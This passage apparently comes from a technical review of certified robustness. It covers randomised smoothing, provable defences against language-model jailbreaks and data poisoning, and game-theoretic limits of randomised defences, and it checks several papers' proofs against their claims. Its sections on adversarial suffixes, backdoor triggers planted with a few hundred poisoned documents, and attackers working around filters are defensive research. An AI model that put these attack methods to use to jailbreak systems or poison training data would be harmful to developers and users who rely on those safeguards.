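Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. For σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than the change needed to move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum. A change of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image shifts each value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

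Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from *n* noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if all *n* copies agree, the limit stays below 1. At 99.9% confidence it is $0.001^{1/n}$, because with any smaller true share, *n* copies would all agree less than 0.1% of the time. Setting $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$ then gives the largest radius that anyone can certify with *n* copies:

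| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Provable $p_A$ | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies of each image from 10,000 to a million takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the largest change that can be certified by about a third. Doubling the noise doubles that limit but makes the images harder to classify.

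### How much of an image benchmark can be certified

The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table compares Hu and colleagues' networks with the smoothing method from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

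| Benchmark | Radius (straight-line) | Orthogonal network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | – | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | – | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | – | 56% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | – | 29% |

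Both papers reported new records for their type of certificate, though not at every radius. For example, an older smoothing method reaches 74.9% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images at radius 1, partly because it can use strong existing models. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so the defender first cleans them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. The certificate stays valid because the proof allows any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front. The denoiser makes mistakes, and Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on noise chosen to make those mistakes as damaging as possible. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 68% to 74%.

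These ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested 2,048 images with a similar denoiser and a classifier they did not retrain, and reached 51.6% at radius 0.5. The comparable version without retraining in Hedayatnia and colleagues' test reached 62%. Chance may explain some of this gap, but the classifiers also differ. Smoothing also took 10,000 noisy copies per image, whereas an orthogonal network needs one pass.

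*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, measured as total change (ℓ₁), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its method is also nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input and calculates how noise passes through that approximation. These figures are worst-case guarantees only if a proof also bounds the approximation error.

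### Smoothing a prompt

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Chen and colleagues instead study defences that mask each token with probability β, or swap it for a random one. The defender runs a harmfulness detector on many copies of the prompt altered in this way, and flags the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold τ.

The proof again requires finding the most vulnerable detector that fits the observed average $p_A$. Each text that the randomisation could produce is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt. The most vulnerable detector puts its high scores on items with a total weight of $p_A$ and the lowest possible total value. If scores can be anything between 0 and 1, this is a fractional knapsack problem, and taking items in increasing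 order of value per unit of weight solves it exactly. If the detector can only answer yes or no, it is a 0–1 knapsack problem. The certificate is then at least as strong, because fewer detectors fit the description, but the computation can grow exponentially. All of the paper's published radii come from the fractional version.

With masking, there are only two kinds of item. If the attacker changes *d* tokens, the randomisation masks all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and what remains could have come from either prompt. Any other copy of the original shows at least one token that the attacker replaced, so it has no value. The most vulnerable detector uses up these worthless items first, which leaves

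$$\text{average score after the attack} \;\ge\; p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

This limits the radius even for a perfect detector. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046 and used a million copies per prompt. If the detector flags every copy, the provable $p_A$ at their 99% confidence level is about 0.0000046 below 1, so $\beta^d$ must be at least 0.00005. With β = 0.25, *d* can be at most 7. Certifying 20 changed tokens would require masking more than 60% of the prompt.

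The measured average radii are close to such limits. With random swaps, they were 2.02 tokens for the GPT-4o detector and 6.41 for Llama-3-8B in the suffix setting, as given earlier. With masking, they were 2.00 and 6.57.

The 20 tokens added in the attack tests are about ten times the GPT-4o radius and three times the Llama radius. The real gap is wider, because the Llama radius of 6.41 does not count added tokens. The defender fixes the first ten tokens of the prompt, adds padding at the end, and randomises everything after the fixed part. The certificate covers replacements in the randomised part but not insertions or deletions, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who appends six tokens to an ordinary prompt.

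A radius of 2.02 may be close to the best possible for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens they would have to remove to make each request harmless. By that estimate, a certificate that keeps flagging only harmful requests could cover at most 2.12 changes on average. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for random swaps reached only 6.62. Most of that gap came from the uniform noise, which hides important words as often as unimportant ones.

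The radii depend on a low threshold. At τ = 0.000046, the defence flags a prompt if its average score is above roughly one in 22,000. Raising τ to 0.1 cut the average radius to zero for the six main configurations with changes allowed anywhere. A low threshold risks flagging harmless prompts, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs using a set of benign prompts without testing it on a separate set. Applying it also takes a lot of computation, because if the true average is just above the threshold, the defender needs about 22,000 copies to expect one flagged copy. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so across 50 prompts, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be about 40%.

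### What the other language-model guarantees assume

Erase-and-check, Kumar and colleagues' procedure of checking every shortened version of a prompt, guarantees protection against 20 added tokens. It can do so because it assumes a weaker attacker who leaves the harmful request intact and adds all the tokens in one block at the end, so the procedure needs only 21 checks. If the attacker could insert tokens anywhere, the defender would have to try every way of deleting up to 20 tokens, which is about $10^{14}$ checks for a 50-token prompt.

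The proof also requires the original request to reappear token for token. Chen and colleagues found that a single extra space between a prompt and a suffix can change how the software divides the text into tokens. If an attacker adds characters rather than whole tokens, there might therefore be no shortened version that matches the original. The filter may well catch a near match, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

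The procedure blocks any prompt with a shortened version that looks harmful, so it also blocks honest users' prompts whose endings make the whole harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Allowing such endings would remove the guarantee, because an attacker could write one too.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This was reasonable for the automatically generated suffixes of the time, which were near-nonsense, but an attacker who knows the defence can look for wording that survives a few typos. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption and certify a version of SmoothLLM that applies the random changes to a detector's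 input. The average certified radius for GPT-4o is 3.84 characters, often less than one word.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the largest claim among the 2026 proposals, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They separate the prompt into a template that the attacker cannot change and the user's tokens. In each run, the model receives the template and a random selection of the user's tokens, and a majority vote across runs decides whether the prompt is safe. They also fine-tune the model to judge prompts from partial text. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens under one standard attack.

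Let ρ be the probability that a random selection of tokens misses every changed token. The theorem requires the leading answer's lead to be more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof shows that it must be more than 2(1 − ρ), which is higher by exactly 1. In the worst case, every selection that includes a changed token switches its vote, so the leading answer loses up to 1 − ρ of the vote and the other answer gains as much. With 70% of tokens kept, a selection misses a single changed token 30% of the time, so the lead would have to be more than 1.4. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so the method cannot certify any change at this setting. Chen and colleagues' formula for masking leads to the same conclusion if τ is set to one half.

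The mistaken condition doesn't produce 14.6 either. With the 100,000 samples Cheng and colleagues used, it would allow at most seven changed tokens. Keeping only 30% of the tokens would make a correct certificate possible for one changed token, but never for two. It would also lower the model's accuracy on harmless questions from 94.1% to 68.2%. The paper describes an attacker who can insert and delete tokens, but its proof covers only replacements because it compares the two prompts position by position.

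The defence may still be effective. In tests, it reduced the success rate of the same attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, though this is evidence only about the attacks tried.

Some certificates cover only random changes to an input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, prove limits on how much a model's internal values shift under random changes to a prompt, such as typos or different formatting. These bounds hold with high probability over the random changes, so they do not cover an attacker who picks the worst one.

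### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

In Zargarbashi and colleagues' standard setup, smoothing takes 2,000 passes through the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. A service that handles a million images a day would need two billion passes a day. Using fewer samples also reduces the radius, as the table of noisy copies shows.

A proposal published in November 2026 replaces the full certificate with a quick check. The defender adds noise to one copy of the input and approves the prediction if the network's score for the chosen label is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender collects a few hundred ordinary inputs, which need no labels, and runs the full certificate once on each. A false approval occurs when the check approves an input although an attack has changed the prediction. Only inputs that fail the full certificate can be falsely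 approved, so the defender picks the lowest threshold at which the quick check approves few enough of the inputs that failed.

How few depends on the attacker. To keep false approvals at or below 5% after an attack of size *r*, the rate on clean inputs must be at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma\big)$$

by the same argument that gives the smoothing radius. At σ = 0.5 this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.41% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The method also counts one extra mistake as a safety margin. With 500 calibration inputs, the lowest rate it can establish is therefore 1 in 501, or 0.2%, and it can approve nothing at a radius of 0.75. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input does reach that radius.

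On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images and the quick check approved 56%. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 55% and 29%. The check takes one pass, but choosing the label still takes 50, so the overall saving is a factor of 39. The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this raised the share approved to 72% and took an average of 829 passes.

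A normal smoothing certificate applies to a specific image, with a small chance of error from sampling. The new guarantee is marginal, so it limits the error rate only on average over future inputs, the choice of calibration inputs, and the noise. If 5% of the images are of one kind, the check could falsely approve every one of them and still satisfy a 5% limit.

The limit also applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of those approved. When the check approves 29% of images, a 5% limit would allow about one approval in six to be wrong. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26% of all images. In a test on news articles with up to five inserted tokens, the check approved only 4.5% of inputs, so a 5% limit would hold even if every approval were wrong.

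Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method for tasks where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. They assume that the attacker can alter an input but cannot control which inputs arrive. That may be realistic for someone who tampers with other people's photographs, but not for someone trying to jailbreak a language model, who writes the request themselves and can keep choosing the kind of request that the check gets wrong.

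Some work on training robust classifiers from the start also uses averages over inputs. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, bound the share of inputs that lie within a distance *r* of the classifier's decision boundary, where a change of that size could flip the classification. Their algorithm finds a classifier that keeps this share small and is nearly as accurate as the best robust one, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows with the inverse square of the permitted excess error. For an excess error of 10%, the exponent is around 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. Lange and colleagues describe provable robustness for large modern systems as far out of reach.

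## Limits on tampering with training data

The certificates so far concern an attacker who alters an input after training. An attacker who tampers with the training data, known as poisoning, can also change how a system treats inputs they never touch. The budget *B* is now the number of training examples the attacker can tamper with. The main certified defence takes a majority vote, as randomised smoothing does, but the votes come from separately trained models instead of from noisy copies of an input.

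### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into *k* parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or deleting other examples doesn't change its part. An inserted or deleted example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two.

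Suppose 31 of 50 models vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 7 vote for other labels. After nine changes the vote could be 22 to 21, so "cat" still wins. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. In general, if the top two labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the prediction withstands

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

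Replacing an example can count twice, because it amounts to a deletion and an insertion. The new version has a different hash and may go to a different part, in which case it affects two models. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four replacements. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can assign parts by the images alone, and each changed label reaches one model. Every model can also learn from all the images without their labels, which helps accuracy a great deal. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, show the difference:

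| Models | Accuracy, any tampering | Median changes withstood | Accuracy, labels only | Median label changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | – | 89.0% | 392 |

The median is the largest attack at which half the test images are still correctly labelled and certified. With 1,000 models and any tampering allowed, fewer than half the images are correctly labelled even without an attack. With *k* models, no certificate can exceed *k*/2, so large certificates need many models, but adding models leaves each one with fewer training examples.

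The defender doesn't need to start with a clean dataset. The theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by no more than the certified number, so if that number is at least nine and an attacker has already inserted nine examples, the answer is still the same as it would have been with clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this kind of defence also covers backdoors, in which a trigger in the input sets off behaviour planted during training, as long as the trigger would do nothing without the poisoned data.

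The proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. This is usually pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models' internals to work out how changed labels could actually affect them.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, so a change to an early token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token and continue from the winning one. They certify stability, meaning that no tampering within the budget can change any of the output's tokens, and validity, meaning that no such tampering can produce a specified harmful output.

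In a hypothetical example, 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 10 votes, "I" gets 7, "Sure" gets 2 and "As" gets 1. Changing two votes is enough to put "I" ahead of "Sorry", so the word is stable against only one change. But "I" may well begin a refusal too. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must change at least five votes, taking four from "Sorry" and one from "I", so that "Sure" has 7 votes and the other two have 6 each. The reply is therefore valid against four changes.

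In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, on 100 examples each, to choose among 150 software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the system's choice of tool. With 500 models, this guarantee cannot exceed 250 examples, so nearly all of them must have agreed on a typical request. However, the system chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, and the certificate applies to wrong choices as well as right ones. Running the models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

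The printed formula for validity mistakenly gives the target's final vote count instead of the number of votes that must change. For the 31–12 vote above, it gives 22 instead of 10. The error makes little difference when the target starts with almost no votes, as in the median tool call.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. With 20 copies of the model OLMo-1B and plain voting, the first token was stable for 94.6% of prompts against one change and 45.5% against nine. The average stable opening shrank from 6.1 tokens to 0.5. Validity lasted longer, with an average harmless stretch of 20.8 tokens against one change and 9.2 against nine.

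An attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for every prompt, so affecting many prompts requires spreading the budget among them. Suppose five models vote 3–2 on each of three prompts, and the attacker can corrupt one model. The majority consists of models 1, 2 and 3 on the first prompt, 1, 4 and 5 on the second, and 2, 4 and 5 on the third. The attacker can change the result on any single prompt, so no prompt can be certified individually. But no model belongs to all three majorities, so at least one prompt will keep its original answer.

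For larger batches, an integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number choices) does this calculation by finding which models to corrupt, within the budget, to overturn as many prompts as possible. Corrupting a model closes a prompt's gap by two votes if the model voted for a leading answer, by one if it voted for a minor answer, and by none if it already voted for the target. The certified share is the share of prompts whose answers the best attack leaves unchanged. This guarantee covers the batch as a whole, so an attacker can still concentrate on a single prompt.

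Ghitu and Wicker report that certifying prompts together raises first-token validity for OLMo-1B, against nine changes, from 54.8% to 99.0%. The 99.0% figure can't be right. If nine changes can overturn a prompt, changing nine of the 20 models at random will overturn it at least 14% of the time. (In the hardest case, the leader has 17 votes and the target has none, so all nine models must come from those 17.) The best attack does at least as well as a random one, so it must overturn at least 14% of the uncertified 45.2%, or about 6.5% of all prompts, which leaves at most 93.5% certified. The error may arise because the program as printed lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the target, which is the reverse of what the proof requires.

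All of these certificates cover only fine-tuning data. The copies that vote start from the same pretrained model, so anything an attacker plants during pretraining reaches all of them.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Studies of pretraining had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents, which made attacks on the largest models seem impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents needed does grow with model size. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger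 phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attack required a fixed share of the tokens, attacking the largest models would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number varies by model and behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model, and none of its 161 runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data.

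The percentage of poisoned data that a small model withstands in a test can be badly misleading for a large one. In Souly and colleagues' smallest standard setup, 0.001% of the tokens is about 70 documents, which is too few for the attack to work. In their largest, it is about 1,500 documents, six times what the attack needs. A proof of robustness to 0.001% poisoning would avoid this problem because it would cover all 1,500 documents, but it is much harder to obtain.

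To withstand changes equal to a share ε of *n* training examples, partition-and-vote needs at least 2ε*n* models, so each model gets at most 1/(2ε) examples. For a share of 0.5%, as in the tool-calling test, that is 100 examples, and collecting more data doesn't raise that limit. To withstand 250 inserted documents in pretraining, a defender would need at least 501 models. If the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model were split among them, each would have enough data for about 26 million parameters, at the same 20 tokens per parameter.

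The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes *m* clean examples, a training set of *n* examples can tolerate only on the order of *n*/*m* poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The number of poisoned examples it can tolerate grows with the training set, unlike in the ordinary training Souly and colleagues studied, but only if the defender keeps adding models and leaves each one small.

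Extra clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't. Their explanation is that without clean examples for contrast, training does not push the model to connect the behaviour with the name. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

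For some kinds of harm, the poisoned share of the training data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to models' ability to predict ordinary text followed a power law in the poisoned share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured models' preferences between pairs of named entities. In its smallest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens shifted the preference by 3 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% shifted it by 18.6. A backdoor is different because the poisoned data only has to teach the model a response to a rare trigger, which the clean data usually doesn't contain.

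*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) formalizes this explanation in a very simple model. In that model, when the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, a network that can learn new features needs a trigger 10 times stronger, while one that can't needs a trigger 100 times stronger.

Anthropic describes the 250-document result as a finding about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and in their smaller experiments further training often weakened it. In a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the attack's success. But those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have such examples.

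### Rewards corrupted over time

Some systems never stop learning, so the attacker's budget has to cover a period of time. An advertising platform, for example, repeatedly chooses which of *K* adverts to show and learns from the clicks. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study this problem when an attacker can falsify some of the feedback. A rival's bots might trigger an advert many times without clicking, to make it look unpopular. The attack budget is the total corruption

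$$C = \sum_{\text{rounds}} \big(\text{largest change to any option's reward in that round}\big)$$

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The defender's loss is the regret, which is how much less the system earns over *T* rounds than it would by always choosing the best option.

Without corruption, standard methods keep regret to the order of log *T* by trying each option for a while and dropping those that look worse. An attacker who corrupts only about log *T* early rounds can make such a method drop the best option for good, so that it incurs regret in every later round. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side, where the slower ones are more resistant to corruption and can override the faster ones. Their regret bound grows in proportion to *C*, but the factor multiplying *C* is large when the options are nearly equal.

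Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove that factor. Their method never drops an option completely, and it bases each phase only on results from the phase before, so false feedback cannot mislead it forever. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

$$KC + \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best option's average reward and that of a worse option *i*. The method doesn't need to know *C* in advance. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists later extensions to other settings, including systems with several learners.

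No method can avoid a loss that grows with the attacker's budget, *C*. Gupta and colleagues consider two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. For the first 2*C* rounds, the attacker tosses a coin each round to decide whether to swap the rewards. This uses a budget of *C* on average and makes the options look identical, so the learner can only guess and loses about *C*, even if it knows the budget.

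A fixed *C* matters less over time. If it is 1,000, the unavoidable loss in this example is 0.1% of the maximum after a million rounds and 0.001% after 100 million. But a click-fraud operation that supplies a constant percentage of the traffic has a budget that grows with *T*. If it can corrupt 1% of all rounds, *C* is *T*/100, and the unavoidable loss stays at about 1% of the maximum however long the system runs. The upper bound is larger because it multiplies *C* by *K*. With ten adverts and 10% of rounds corrupted, *KC* equals *T*, which is the most the platform could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing.

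## Who moves first, and what randomising gains

Most certificates assume that the attacker moves last. The defender commits to a system, and the proof covers whatever change the attacker then chooses. Moving last can't hurt, because a player who has seen the other side's choice can always ignore it. If $L(d,a)$ is the defender's loss when defence *d* meets attack *a*, then

$$\max_a \min_d L(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a L(d,a)$$

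In this order-of-play inequality, the attacker commits first on the left side and the defender commits first on the right. It holds because, for any *d* and *a*, the smallest loss against *a* is at most $L(d,a)$, which is at most the largest loss for *d*. This requires no assumptions about the game, although with infinitely many options the maxima and minima may be approached but not attained.

Suppose a mail provider has two spam filters, F and G. One edit gets a message past F and a different edit gets it past G, but the spammer can make only one of them, because both together would ruin the message. Let the provider's loss be the probability that the spam gets through. If the spammer commits first, the provider uses the filter that still works, and its loss is 0. If the provider commits first, the spammer makes the matching edit and always gets through, so the loss is 1.

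If the provider tosses a fair coin for each message to choose between the filters, either edit works half the time. If the spammer tosses a fair coin to choose between the edits, either filter fails half the time. The loss is then 50% whoever commits first, as long as the result of the toss stays hidden.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this to every zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many options, can choose among them at random and cares about the average loss:

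$$\min_{p}\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p}[L(d,a)] \;=\; \max_{q}\min_{d}\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[L(d,a)]$$

Here *p* and *q* are the two sides' mixed strategies. The theorem also assumes that both sides can work out their best responses, however much computation that takes.

Randomising may not help when the players have infinitely many options. In a game where two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, whatever odds one player commits to, the other can name a number large enough to win 99% of the time. The game therefore has no value, even when the players can randomise.

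An attacker who alters images can choose from infinitely many changes, and a defender can choose from infinitely many networks. Standard extensions of the minimax theorem to infinite games, such as Sion's, need further conditions, including that one player's set of strategies is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) points out that such conditions do not hold in general when classifiers face attackers.

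Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the gap between moving first and moving second closes if the defender can use any random mixture of classifiers and the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance. The loss must be bounded, and it must not suddenly drop at the limit of a series of ever-better attacks. Counting errors meets both conditions for ordinary neural networks if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error.

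Under these conditions, an attacker who has never seen the mixture can do as much damage as one who has studied it. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to optimal unless the set of classifiers is finite or meets a further continuity condition.

### Repeated tries

The 50% in the example is the chance that a single message gets through. If the provider tosses a fresh coin for each message and the spammer sends ten, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or about 99.9%. The minimax theorem still holds, because it concerns the average loss per message. Someone trying to get a single piece of malware into a company is playing a different game, in which the payoff depends on whether at least one message gets through.

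An attacker who keeps resending the same input to a randomised classifier may eventually get a wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability *p*, it is right on all *N* independent tries with probability $p^N$. Resending doesn't help against a version that reuses the same random numbers, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell as the attacker resent each image, while the accuracy of the fixed version stayed level.

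However, their attacker only resends the same input. If the mail provider tosses one coin for the whole campaign, a spammer who repeats the same edit gets through either every time or never, while one who tries both edits will get through by the second message. If the provider tosses a new coin for each message, two messages give a 75% chance of getting through. Fixing the random draw therefore protects against an attacker who repeats one edit, but can help one who varies it.

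How much repeated tries help an attacker also depends on how a defence's failures are spread across messages. Suppose a randomised filter lets through 1% of attacks. If it always fails on the same 1% of messages, repeating a message doesn't help. If it fails on every message 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting any chosen message through. A bound on the average loss for a single try doesn't distinguish between these cases.

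Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a single, well-designed attack. For randomised smoothing, fixing the noise made no difference once the classifier voted over about five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original method. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, was almost as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise.

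Fixing the noise did lower the measured robustness of DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure classified 88% of images correctly under attack with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the denoising. But the loss of 21 percentage points is substantial and fits poorly with their general claim that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness. Since a short, predictable cycle recovered the whole loss, the changing noise may mainly have disrupted the attack's search. An attack built for the cycle might succeed more often.

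Other evidence suggests that the benefit of randomness is often overestimated. Gao, Papernot and colleagues found in 2022 that most defences that randomly transform an input before classifying it are weaker than people had thought, and are not random enough to withstand even standard attacks.

### When a fixed rule does as well

In the spam example, the provider chooses between F and G but never runs both. A provider that can run both has other options. Suppose that each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, that these are different messages for each filter, and that half of all mail is spam:

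| Rule | Spam that gets through | Harmless mail blocked | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin between F and G | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Block if either filter flags the message | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The coin's error is the average of the two fixed rules' errors, so one of them must do at least as well as the coin. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that this holds for any randomised classifier with two labels. Each of their fixed rules blocks an input if the randomised classifier's probability of blocking it is above some threshold. The change to a spam message that lowers this probability the most is the attacker's best change against both the randomised classifier and every fixed rule. Under mild conditions, the randomised classifier's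 error is therefore the average of the fixed rules' errors over all thresholds, so the rule with the best threshold does at least as well.

The defender can therefore use a weighted vote among filters instead of choosing one at random. Similarly, instead of adding random noise to a single copy of the input, the defender can take a vote over many noisy copies, as in randomised smoothing. The right threshold for the vote need not be one half. In the table, F and G would tie under a majority vote, and breaking the tie the wrong way lets all the spam through.

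Randomising does help a defender who has to pick from a limited set of classifiers. The mail provider in the opening section, who could afford only one check per message, cut its guaranteed loss from 70% to 50% by mixing. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the benefit:

$$\text{error of the mixture} = \text{average error of its members} - \text{average matching penny gap}$$

All errors here are measured under attack. For each input, the matching penny gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool by choosing a separate change for each member, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. It is named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For F and G, a spam message has a gap of 1 − ½ = ½. If every change that fools one member fools all the other vulnerable members, the gap is zero and the best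 single member does at least as well as the mixture. Even with a positive gap, the mixture may not beat its best member, because it also includes worse ones.

In one of the paper's examples, no linear classifier has an error below 1/3, but choosing between two of them with a fair coin gives an error of 1/4. A fixed combination of the same two does better still, and it can beat 1/3 because it isn't linear. The data are distributed so that any fixed rule's error is a multiple of 1/6, so a fixed rule that does at least as well as the coin must have an error of 1/6 or less.

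The example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomising has the same weakness. Half the inputs are labelled negative and sit at 0 on a line, and the other half are labelled positive and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, each of which treats one end of the line as positive. Under attack, either classifier alone misclassifies every input, while choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives an expected error of 75%. But a classifier that labels every input negative has an error of 50%. The 75% is therefore the value of the game only if the defender is restricted to the original two classifiers.

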